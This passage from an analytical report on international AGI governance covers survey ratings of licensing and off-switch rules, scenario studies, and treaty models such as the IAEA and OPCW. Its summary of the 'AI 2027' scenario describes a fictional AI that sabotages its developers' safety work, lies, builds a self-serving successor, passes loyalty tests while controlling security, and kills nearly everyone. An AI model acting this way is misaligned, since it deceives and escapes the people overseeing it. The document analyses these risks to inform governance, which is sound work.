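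Once the system was in use, audit software inside it would report continuously to the regulator, which would be connected to the UN agency. If the AGI did something unexpected, software would also pause it and start an evaluation. Independent inspectors could arrive unannounced, and users would keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, from which investigators could reconstruct a decision. Governments and the UN could intercept chip deliveries to serious repeat offenders and restrict their electricity.

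The UN agency's exact role is unclear. In most of the report, the agency certifies national procedures, which might mean reviewing a few dozen countries. But one rule requires the developer to prove safety "prior to UN certification of a national license", which suggests that the agency would review each system. That would take many more staff and give the UN something close to a veto over products. Governments would want to know which role the agency would have before signing, and participants who rated the rule may have had different roles in mind.

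The system would cover only nonmilitary AGI, but participants rated the "ability to address and deter dangerous AGI arms races" among the most important features of the UN agency, and 66% gave it 9 or 10. One participant called it a contradiction to license civilian systems to prevent an arms race. Another asked, "How will a civilian agency control AGI proliferation by military agencies?"

Much of this design came from the organisers. While the survey was open, the Millennium Project listed national licences with UN certification, proof of safety through simulations, and continuous audit software that could switch an AGI off in its slides for a planning meeting on 25 and 26 November 2023. In the survey's first question, the organisers asked what "design concepts" a UN AGI agency should have for certifying national licences. They did not ask in any of the six questions about rules whether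 there should be such an agency, although people could object in the comments and many did.

### Strong support for the off-switch, less for licensing

Participants scored each rule on a scale with a maximum of 10, and the report gives the share who chose 9 or 10. These are the highest and lowest scores, together with the main parts of the licensing system:

| Proposed rule or feature | Rated 9 or 10 |
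|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable the human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that violates its operating rules | 70% |
| The developer proves safety before UN certification | 57% |
| Compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI | 57% |
| Proof of alignment with agreed international values | 50% |
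| Unannounced inspections by authorised third parties | 47% |
| National licensing procedures, as a "trust label" | 39% |
| The power to intercept chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Continuous auditing through software embedded in every AGI | 29% |
| Learning from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

Participants supported rules for AGI itself much more strongly than the institutions that would enforce them. Three-quarters gave a top score to an off-switch that AGI cannot disable, but only 39% did so for national licensing, even though the whole design depends on it. Schuett and colleagues had a similar result earlier in 2023, when AI experts supported testing models more strongly than notifying governments. One participant in the Delphi explained that limits built into the AGI seemed more realistic and would reassure users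 sooner.

A low figure in this table doesn't necessarily mean opposition. The report does not give the rest of the distribution, so if 28% of a rule's scores were 9 or 10, most of the others might have been 8 or might have been 2. Gordon advises researchers to report the median and the spread of opinion, but the Millennium Project reported neither for the 41 rules.

It also does not report how many people rated each rule. The only related figure is a total of 2,109 answers. If each rating counted separately, roughly 180 people rating 41 rules would have produced more than 7,000 answers. The total is consistent with counting each person's response to one of the survey's 12 questions as a single answer, which gives an average of about 176 people per question.

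The scores also mixed what participants wanted with what they thought possible. One participant liked the idea of UN governance software inside every AGI but gave it only 7 because it seemed unrealistic. A 10 for monitoring early signs of superintelligence was meant mainly to make discussion of the subject more likely, according to the participant's comment. Gordon's handbook avoids this problem in its example of a survey about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, where participants score each proposal once for effectiveness and once for practicality. With separate scores, the Millennium Project could have shown whether participants disliked embedded audit software or only doubted that anyone could build it.

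Some rules were nearly duplicates, so comparing their scores gives a rough check on how much the wording mattered. The rule that AGI must identify itself as AI got a top score from 74% of respondents, but a later rule that AGI "must specify that output is generated by an AGI" got one from only 60%. Continuous auditing got a top score from 29% when the rule specified embedded software and from 44% when it called for "continuous audit systems" that keep AI in line with society's values. The paired rules are not identical, and respondents may have had reasons for scoring them differently. But because such similar proposals differed by 14 or 15 points, a five-point gap between very different ones is weak evidence that respondents preferred one to the other.

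The study included a blank category called "Others", which 31% of respondents rated 9 or 10. It ranked above the rules on embedded auditing, compassion, and learning from the weapons treaties.

None of this affected the Millennium Project's recommendations. Its executive summary lists the rules under headings for developers, governments, the UN and users, but leaves out their scores, so it doesn't show which rules the panel considered most important. The first recommendation for the UN, to learn from the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, had the lowest score of all 41 rules. It may still be good advice. Participants might have scored it low because they thought those treaties had worked badly, or because it didn't seem to belong in a survey about AGI.

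### Five models and no winner

The survey then asked how effective each of five models of global governance would be, from "very high" to "very low". In the order of the report's ranking, they were:

- **Mixed body with AI tools.** Governments, companies, academics and civil society would govern AGI together. Narrow AI systems would carry out particular tasks and report to them and to national agencies.
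- **UN agency with partners.** A UN AGI agency would lead, with some work going to the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme.
- **Decentralised AGI.** AGI would emerge from many developers working together, as on the SingularityNET network, and nobody would own it.
- **Supervised chips.** The most powerful AI chips would go into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision, and every party to a treaty would have equal access. The Millennium Project credits this idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky.
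- **Two UN divisions.** A UN AI agency would have one division for narrow AI, including frontier models, and another for AGI.

The report gives the number of people who chose each rating, so anyone can check the percentages:

| Model | Respondents | High or very high, as published | High or very high, recalculated | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed body with AI tools | 179 | 51% | 50% | 20% |
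| UN agency with partners | 184 | 47% | 46% | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI | 187 | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Supervised chips | 180 | 42% | 42% | 36% |
| Two UN divisions | 190 | 41% | 41% | 26% |

The published figures for the top two models are slightly too high because the Millennium Project rounded the "high" and "very high" shares before adding them. For the mixed body, 30 of 179 people chose "very high" and 60 chose "high", which is 50.3% combined. Rounded separately, the shares are 17% and 34%, which add up to 51%.

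The error is small, but the gaps between the models are small too. The mixed body got 90 favourable ratings and the UN agency got 85. In a random sample of 179 people, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points. The top and bottom models are nine points apart, and results from two separate random samples of this size would have to differ by about ten points to be statistically significant. Since many of the same people rated all five models, comparing each person's own ratings would be a more sensitive test, but the report does not include individual answers.

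These calculations make the ranking look more reliable than it is, because the panel was not a random sample. People chose whether to sign in and which questions, if any, to answer. Gordon states that a Delphi's results do not predict the views of a larger population, or even of another Delphi panel. A few dozen more international lawyers or members of SingularityNET could have changed which model ranked first.

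The order also depends on how one combines the ratings. If "very high" counts as 5 and "very low" as 1, the mixed body still leads with an average of 3.4, but supervised chips fall to last place with 3.1, behind the two UN divisions. The median, which Gordon prefers, separates the models even less. Four have a median of "50/50" and the mixed body has a median of "high", but all five would have tied if one person had marked the mixed body "50/50" instead.

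Participants could rate more than one model highly, and many must have done so, because at most 229 people gave 412 favourable ratings. Some of the models could also be combined. A UN agency could have two divisions, use narrow AI for monitoring and supervise computing centres. The mixed body already combines two ideas, and one participant liked the AI tools but thought that choosing the body's members might be harder than solving the technical problems. In three comments, participants predicted that decentralised AGI would happen, or probably would, whatever governments did, but it's hard to know from that forecast whether they would rate the model as effective.

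The clearest difference is that 64 of 180 people rated supervised chips low or very low, while 35 of 179 gave the mixed body those ratings. Rounding or a few changed ratings could not explain this gap of 16 percentage points, but it describes only this panel. Some critics thought it was too late for this approach, or that anyone with a powerful gaming computer could develop AI. Others worried that hackers would attack the computing centres, or doubted that governments would hand their most advanced systems to a third party. But 75 people rated supervised chips highly, so this model divided the panel more than the others did.

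The Millennium Project wrote in its summary that most of the panel agreed that AGI governance must be both global and national, with businesses, academics and civil society taking part. Participants did not rate that statement itself. More than half of those who rated the closest governance model favored it, and the survey included no option for a moratorium or for leaving AGI to national law.

### Objections and replies

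Some of the study's most useful material is in the comments, where several participants objected to central parts of the design. Gordon says the value of a Delphi lies in the ideas it generates, including those that people disagree about.

Many respondents doubted that the UN could enforce anything. One wrote, "It is not likely that a UN agency can enforce regulations in sovereign countries," and suggested relying on persuasion instead. Another pointed to the poor record on landmines, drugs, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and added that AGI would be much harder to check because inspectors could at least physically look at those. A third expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research, in which case a civilian agency would never see it.

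The Millennium Project's summary acknowledges the problem, mentioning nuclear proliferation, landmines and greenhouse gases. It argues that some form of global governance, enforced by national governments, would still be necessary because most participants recognised unregulated AGI as a common threat to human existence. Glenn made a similar argument two years later in *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, which the Club of Rome published. He wrote that shared fear of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race led to agreements to manage it during the Cold War, and that shared fear of an AGI race should lead to similar agreements.

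This explains why governments might sign an agreement, but the participants had asked what would happen when a government broke it. Leaving enforcement to national governments works if the offender is a company that its government wants to control, but fails if the government is behind the project or wants the company to win. One participant made the more practical suggestion of offering early access to the best chips and research to developers who volunteered for monitoring, since this person thought compulsory registration would only drive developers underground. That could attract companies that need chips, though it would do little about a state that makes its own.

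The proof-of-alignment rule would require developers to prove that an AGI follows agreed values. Half of those who rated it gave it 9 or 10, but some participants objected. One could not see what would count as proof, since people cannot prove this even about one another. Another wrote that "provable AGI seems like a fantasy", because outsiders can judge a mind only by what it does. A third found "safety" too vague and proposed starting with red lines, such as a ban on self-replication or on helping terrorists design biological weapons. Developers would then have to provide formal proofs that a system would not cross them.

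In June 2024 the Millennium Project's *Briefing Sheet* (2024) called for draft legislation under which NIST, the US standards institute, would prepare simulations to test the safety of AGI before licensing. Replacing proof with testing makes the demand more realistic, because a regulator can run a test and publish the result. But passing a simulation shows only how the system behaved in that simulation, and an AGI capable enough to need a licence might recognise that it was being tested. The red lines have an advantage here because officials in different countries could more easily agree that a system had copied itself than that it had good values.

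Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics had even more support than proof of alignment, with 60% of participants rating them 9 or 10. In Asimov's stories, a robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. One participant objected that "Asimov's three laws are a fictional plot device that Asimov himself repeatedly parodies" and linked to a critique. The report includes no reply to this comment, and its summary still tells developers to respect the laws.

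Asimov's laws also conflict with the panel's favourite rule, which had 75% support and forbids an AGI to prevent human intervention. If an official ordered an AGI running a hospital's life-support equipment to shut down, Asimov's first law would require it to refuse if patients would die, but the panel's rule would forbid it to prevent the shutdown. A drafter would have to decide which rule takes precedence, and the survey results don't help with this because participants rated each rule on its own. Another participant warned that attackers could exploit an AGI's off-switch or that somebody could trigger it by mistake, and suggested making it possible to switch off parts of an AGI separately.

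David Wood, who helped write the study's original 22 questions and conducted some of the interviews, has since changed his priorities. In *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025), he reviewed Glenn's book, praising it but noting that it contains many contradictory suggestions. He wrote that he now cared more about pausing work that could lead to self-improving AI than about governing AGI as it arrives. When readers objected that some developers were ungovernable, he replied that any organisation can be governed with enough public or political will, and that small laboratories probably lack the computing power to build such AI first. Wood put the chance of a pause at about two in three, while one of his readers put it at one in a hundred.

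## Scenarios of how governance succeeds or fails

Participants in the Delphi study rated each rule separately, so nobody had to explain what would happen if a company hid its best system from inspectors, or if a government helped it do so. Scenario writers have to answer such questions, because each event must lead to the next.

### How writers build a scenario

Scenario work starts with drivers, the forces that could change the outcome most and that nobody can predict well. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), lists five: what the most advanced models can do, who owns them, how safe they are, how people and businesses use them, and the geopolitical setting. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, places its five scenarios mainly by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations develop the most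 advanced systems. The scenarios run from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

The writers then choose an assumption for each driver, such as fast progress and three leading companies, and work out the consequences by asking at each step who would react and how. Finally, they look for decision points, where a different choice would have led to a different outcome.

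Suppose a treaty drafter wants to test the Millennium Project's licensing system in this way. Two drivers with two values each give four cases, and the drafter might fill them in like this:

| | A few developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Regulators can spend months on each system | Applications pile up, and some countries license leniently to attract business |
| **Fast progress** | A system is out of date before its audit ends, and companies keep their best models in-house | Some developers never apply, and regulators find out too late |

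Licensing seems to work well in only one of the four scenarios. The drafter now knows that a licensing scheme needs a rule for models that companies use but never release, and a way to find developers who don't apply for a license. The exercise doesn't show which scenario is most likely.

Exploratory scenarios differ from forecasts mainly in that they don't commit to a probability or a best guess. Events can therefore prove a forecast wrong but can't refute an exploratory scenario in the same sense, though it may still be inconsistent or useless. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, calls its scenarios "not predictive" and chose them partly because they would provoke thought. If one scenario in five ends in disaster, this doesn't mean that the writers put the chance of disaster at 20%.

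### The Millennium Project's third phase

In July 2024, The Millennium Project (2024) announced initial drafts of five scenarios that would run to 2035 and range "from failure to success". The scenarios are by Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, Jose Cordeiro and Jerome Glenn. Todorova represents Bulgaria on AI at UNESCO, and Cordeiro chairs the Millennium Project's Venezuelan branch.

The five scenarios took two more years to finish. The Millennium Project (2026) released them on 15 August 2026 as the last part of a 169-page report, *Future AI–AGI*. Its web page about the study describes them as "in peer review", so either the page is out of date or the scenarios were published before the review ended.

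The Millennium Project sells the report, and its free announcements name the authors but don't describe any of the plots, so the turning points in the scenarios by Goertzel, Todorova, Cordeiro and Glenn are not public. The authors might not agree on what success is, judging by their earlier positions. Goertzel opposed worldwide enforcement when the Millennium Project interviewed him, Glenn wants a UN agency, and Wood now puts a pause first.

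The group is also narrow. Glenn runs the Millennium Project, and Todorova, Wood and Cordeiro chair or co-chair its national branches. Goertzel, the only outsider, had contributed to the first phase. Five people who have discussed a subject together for years may overlook the same things, even if their scenarios end in very different ways.

### David Wood's account of a failure

Seven weeks before the Millennium Project announced its drafts, Wood (2024), one of the five authors, published a detailed scenario in *Dateline* in which governance fails and humanity is gone by 2036. Wood does not identify it as his contribution to the third phase, and his chapter in the 2026 report may differ.

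The first turning point is a huge UN assembly in the spring of 2025, called "AI: the people decide". The UN holds it in response to critics who, after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, complain that talk about future models distracts from discrimination, lost jobs and facial recognition. Delegates declare their support for justice and employment and hardly discuss frontier models. Accelerationists, who want superintelligence as soon as possible, have quietly encouraged this focus. Afterwards, states restrict almost nothing except AI connected to nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and even there they take only token steps.

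A coalition of safety advocates later persuades politicians to sign three pledges: that AI should never have sole control of dangerous weapons, that an independent licensing body should audit advanced systems before release, and that developers should work on tamper-proof remote shutdown mechanisms. The pledges resemble rules that the Delphi panel had rated a few months before. In Wood's story, the pledges fail because politicians ignore violations and because secretive developers, who have far more money than the coalition, never join. The panel rated an off-switch much higher than the licensing that would enforce it, and Wood describes what could happen if governments had the same preference.

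In this scenario, warnings don't help. In 2028 an anti-technology group gets an AI to design a virus that kills nearly a billion people. Governments briefly revive a neglected European law and then lose interest. In 2029 a cult almost starts a nuclear war, and hackers from another country stop it at the last minute. Safety advocates hope that this near miss will finally change minds, but accelerationists conclude that they must go faster, so that good people get superintelligence before bad people do.

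Wood's story bears on whether smaller AI disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one, a question that divided LEAP's forecasters. Wood gives a believable reason why a near miss might speed up a race. The story is less convincing about the pandemic, since it's hard to imagine governments forgetting a billion deaths within a year. Wood also cites the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019 as an ignored warning, but leaves out that regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft after the second crash.

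In Wood's scenario, the end comes through climate disasters, a hasty attempt to re-engineer the weather, biological attacks, and malware that sets off nuclear weapons connected to faulty AI. None of this requires a superintelligence to plan it, so a treaty that covered only AGI would have missed much of the danger. The Millennium Project's licensing system depends on a sharp distinction between narrow and general AI, which Wood lists among humanity's mistakes because it put different people in charge of the safety of each.

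Wood calls the story "self-unfulfilling" because he wrote it to help prevent the events it describes, so it doesn't matter that the UN never held the assembly he imagined. He ends by advising that people agree on warning signs in advance, act on them when they appear, and expect governance to develop in steps rather than emerge complete from one negotiation.

### Two endings for "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario that aims for "predictive accuracy". The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

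*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research and is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of its models, and by August the leading Chinese developer is two months behind. China wants an arms control treaty, but American diplomats do not pursue its overtures. In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging their safety work. An insider tells the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company executives and officials. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story branches on its decision.

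In the race ending, OpenBrain continues development, and Agent-4 secretly designs a successor that serves its own interests. China's leader offers large concessions for a pause in November 2027, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them. In 2029 the United States and China sign a deal to replace their AIs with a single jointly designed system, but the AIs have built it to serve themselves, and it kills almost everyone in 2030.

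In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut the system down. They go back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President forces the five next-largest American developers to close their AGI projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

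In one scenario, American and Chinese diplomats meet in December 2027. They consider pausing AI development, merging their research, or creating an international inspectorate, and their engineers think that monitoring devices attached to the chips could verify a deal. But neither government trusts the devices enough or wants to appear to give in, so they reach no agreement. They agree to a treaty only in July 2028, after China's AI has secretly offered to betray China and the American AI has accepted. Both countries then install chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI.

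AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has two endings with similar treaties between the United States and China. In both, the countries replace their chips and install a jointly designed AI under international monitoring, and an inspector who checked the chips might have reported full compliance either way. People survive in one ending and go extinct in the other, because the American AI that helped negotiate the treaty was trustworthy only in the first. If AI 2027 is right about this, governments need to reach an agreement while people can still understand its terms.

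International organisations hardly matter in either ending of AI 2027. In the scenario, European leaders hold summits in October 2027 to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but the US government carries on. Even the slowdown ending, which the AI Futures Project does not recommend, would disappoint most supporters of global governance, because it leaves ten to twenty American executives and officials in charge of superintelligence.

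*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praises the scenario as a whole but doubts that the slowdown ending could happen, finding "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in it. The criticism has force because OpenBrain has to catch a system more capable than its own researchers and rebuild it safely within months, before China pulls ahead.

The project published its preferred scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", in July 2026. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety research. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The important change from the slowdown ending is that governments reach the deal before superintelligence exists, so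 people can negotiate it themselves.

### Checking the story against 2026

*AI 2027* makes dated predictions, which its forecasters have been checking against events. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still put more than half its probability on later years. Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, which implies about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least as fast.

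The authors graded their predictions for 2025 in February 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If the whole calendar stretched by that factor from April 2025, the story's superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027. Superintelligence would come in the spring of 2029 instead of December 2027. (This is crude, because the story speeds up once AI does most of the research.)

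Their forecasts have since moved closer again. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, because the length of task that AI could complete was doubling faster. The tracker assessed 53 of the story's predictions and rated 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The share at least on track rises to 87% if only the 31 predictions with a clear verdict are counted.

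The story predicted that OpenBrain would have revenue of $35 billion in 2026. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, reporting in the spring of 2026 put OpenAI's revenue at $25 billion or more a year and Anthropic's at $19–20 billion, based on what each was earning at the time. If OpenAI earned at an annual rate of $25 billion in the first quarter, it would need to average an annual rate of about $38 billion over the other three quarters to reach $35 billion. A company growing so quickly could do this, so the prediction was about the right size, though only full-year accounts can settle it.

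Revenue is a test of the story's economic forecasts but not much of a test of its political ones. The American government acted earlier than it does in the story, where the White House first tightens its hold on the leading company in February 2027 by adding security terms to a defence contract. The real government cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. A government that intervenes before a crisis has more options than the one in the story, whose Oversight Committee meets when the dangerous system is already running much of the company.

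### How much depends on speed

Other researchers begin from different assumptions about speed, the number of leading developers and the role of the state, and they reach different advice.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI report, describes four paths. In the first, a light-touch approach, governments mostly leave companies alone. In the second, the United States runs a national project and tries to gain control over AI development worldwide. In the third, rival states hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Barnett and Scher favour the fourth, a coordinated halt, which a later draft agreement spells out in treaty language.

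They believe that AI will soon outperform experts in every field and that the present course will probably end in catastrophe. The dangers they list include loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. This range matters when choosing between the paths, because a successful national project might keep AI away from terrorists while making war or authoritarian rule more likely.

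The paths can also follow one another. "AI 2027" starts with a light touch, turns to sabotage when the President orders cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, and reaches something like a national project by November 2027. It never includes an "off switch", Barnett and Scher's name for the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work. Governments could build one before they agreed to use it. This is probably the most practical idea in Barnett and Scher's scheme, because states aren't yet willing to make that decision.

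The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was more cautious about speed in its work on AI trajectories to 2030. It considered four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates, without committing to one. The scenarios cover what AI will be able to do but not how governments will respond. They are useful for testing a treaty's details. For example, a fixed limit on training compute might burden harmless research if progress stalled and be obsolete within a year if it accelerated, so a drafter would want a quick way to revise it.

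Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that the transition will be sudden in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because after a method is invented, companies must turn it into products, and hospitals, courts and banks must learn to use those products safely.

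Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose non-proliferation, meaning keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licensing, export controls or limits on open models. They think such rules are hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and costs fall, and would also concentrate power and leave society dependent on a handful of companies, with poor defences if one of them failed. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at absorbing attacks and accidents whoever has the technology. To counter phishing, for instance, they would rely more on email filters than on a model that refuses to write persuasive messages.

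| Work | Speed | Leading developers | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Superintelligence within about three years | One American company, with a Chinese rival months behind | Intervene late, and sign a treaty once AI is superhuman |
| Barnett and Scher | Soon | Depends on the path | Stand back, race, sabotage or halt |
| OECD | From a stall to an acceleration by 2030 | Left open | Left open |
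| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades for wide use | Preferably many | Build resilience and avoid restricting access |

The mathematical proofs and long programming tasks that AI completed in 2026 are evidence against the view that its abilities would grow slowly. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who mainly argue that adoption will be slow. For example, a hospital can take ten years to trust a system that already outperforms its doctors.

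Criminals and AI companies can adopt new AI faster than hospitals can. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs no retraining programme or regulator's approval. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the same day, and nearly all the acceleration in "AI 2027" happens in such research. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is probably that research also needs slow experiments and feedback from the real world. The AI Futures Project partly accepts this. In its scenario, hundreds of thousands of superhuman AI researchers speed up progress only about fifty times because they lack the computing power to run enough experiments. The two sides disagree mostly about how much such limits slow research, and AI companies' internal records could help settle that.

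### Why a detailed story persuades

A story usually becomes more believable as it gains detail, although every added detail makes it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the same break in relations, but the second group gave it a probability more than three times as high. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by providing a reason for it.

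The slowdown ending of "AI 2027" requires at least eight things to go right, including the leak, the committee's vote, the discovery of Agent-4's lies, the safer redesign and the avoidance of war. If each had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight would be about 17%. At 90% each, it would be 43%. A reader who finds every step plausible can easily be far more confident in the whole sequence than these figures warrant. The same calculation applies to the race ending and to Wood's story, which has more steps than either ending.

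Scenarios can reach many people who are not specialists. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read "AI 2027", including the American vice president, J.D. Vance. A table of median forecasts is unlikely to reach so many. A politician who remembers one story may prepare for it and neglect the others. "AI 2027" has two endings, but this only partly solves the problem, because both follow from the same events up to October 2027.

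The AI Futures Project replies that writing out the whole sequence made it notice questions it had missed, much as the American military learns from war games about Taiwan. One detail in the story supports this. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment. By the spring of 2027 it is running 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer on its own computers, and the British government doesn't know.

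Nearly all the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment. OpenBrain, the fictional company in "AI 2027", could have made and kept that promise while using unassessed models internally. The survey's statement did not test whether "deployment" included a company's own use, and the promise is meaningless if it doesn't. A treaty drafter can fix this with one sentence defining deployment to include internal use, which is worth adding even if almost nothing else in "AI 2027" comes true.

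In another such detail, American diplomats at the June 2028 talks with China suspect that China's AI is only pretending to be loyal and offer a set of tests. China runs the tests in its own data centres, where the same AI may control security, and the AI passes. None of the rules in the Delphi study settled who should control the computers on which inspectors run tests. Survey designers could ask experts about this, and panels such as LEAP could estimate the probability of each step in a scenario, which its writers are poorly placed to judge.

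## Institutions modelled on existing international bodies

Most proposals for international AI governance take an existing organisation as their model. In spring 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Others want AI counterparts to the bodies that oversee aviation, assess climate science and study particle physics. In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions.

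Modelling an AI institution on an existing body takes three steps: deciding what job needs doing, finding a body that does it, and checking whether the conditions behind its success also hold for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) is thorough about the first step. It lists eight jobs, including safety research, setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, and divides them among four possible institutions. Most analogies have problems at the third step, partly because people tend to choose famous bodies that survived and forget the ones that governments rejected.

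Four bodies come up often:

| Body | Legal basis | Main work | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Its Statute, in force since 1957, and safeguards agreements with states | Inspects the nuclear material that states declare | Penalties, which are up to the UN Security Council |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | The Chicago Convention of 1944 | Sets minimum standards and audits national regulators | Licensing pilots and banning airlines |
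| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | A joint decision of two UN bodies in 1988 | Assesses published research | All decisions about policy |
| CERN | A convention of 1953 among European states | Runs a shared physics laboratory | Any control over research elsewhere |

### Inspecting what states declare

IAEA inspectors work much like auditors, comparing a state's records of its declared nuclear material with what they find. If a plant begins the year with 300 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 100 kg and ships out 150 kg, it should have 250 kg left. If the inspectors find only 220 kg, the missing 30 kg is more than the roughly 25 kg that the agency treats as enough for a bomb.

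This method would not work for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies the weights leaves the originals behind, so inspectors would find nothing missing. It would work better for chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies make.

Uranium enrichment still requires large plants, but AI training keeps getting cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million in July 2023 would cost about $2 million in December 2026, and many more organisations could afford it.

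Inspectors can also miss what a state doesn't declare. Iraq's secret nuclear sites came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the IAEA then began to use material from national intelligence services, which it showed to only a few staff and checked for itself.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) acquired its powers slowly, as critics reviewed by Maas and Villalobos point out. It began in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and gained stronger powers of verification in 1997. Glenn thinks AGI that can improve itself may be two to five years away, so an AI agency might need from the start the kind of powers the IAEA took forty years to get. OpenAI's founders wanted an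 agency that could also restrict how widely a company deployed a system, whereas the IAEA cannot limit how many power stations a country builds.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states into two classes: five may keep nuclear weapons, and the treaty's inspections verify only the declarations of the others. An AI treaty modelled on it would probably put the United States and China in the privileged class, and its inspectors would then have no right to enter the companies most likely to build AGI. The other states accepted the nuclear treaty partly because it promised them help with nuclear power. Stafford and Trager, whose work Maas and Villalobos also review, suggest a similar bargain for AI, in which countries far behind give up the race in return for access to the leader's technology. This bargain would offer much less to a close rival, which might still hope to win.

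If the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the state to the Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. Trager and colleagues consider this route too political and slow for AI. They add that governments were the first to develop nuclear technology, whereas companies and universities lead in AI. An AI inspector would therefore have to look at companies' trade secrets, and some states probably used the IAEA to learn about other countries' technology.

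### Chemical weapons and disease as precedents

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü is a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Robinson complained in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI* that governments' commitments remained voluntary. She repeated the call that she and The Elders, a group of former leaders, first made in May 2023 for an international AI safety body.

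The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may be a better model for AI than the IAEA. It implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, applies the same rules to every member and allows none to keep chemical weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, allows some members to have nuclear weapons but not others. OPCW inspectors also visit private factories, because a chemical such as thiodiglycol can be used to make either ink or mustard gas. These visits are evidence that private companies can tolerate international inspectors.

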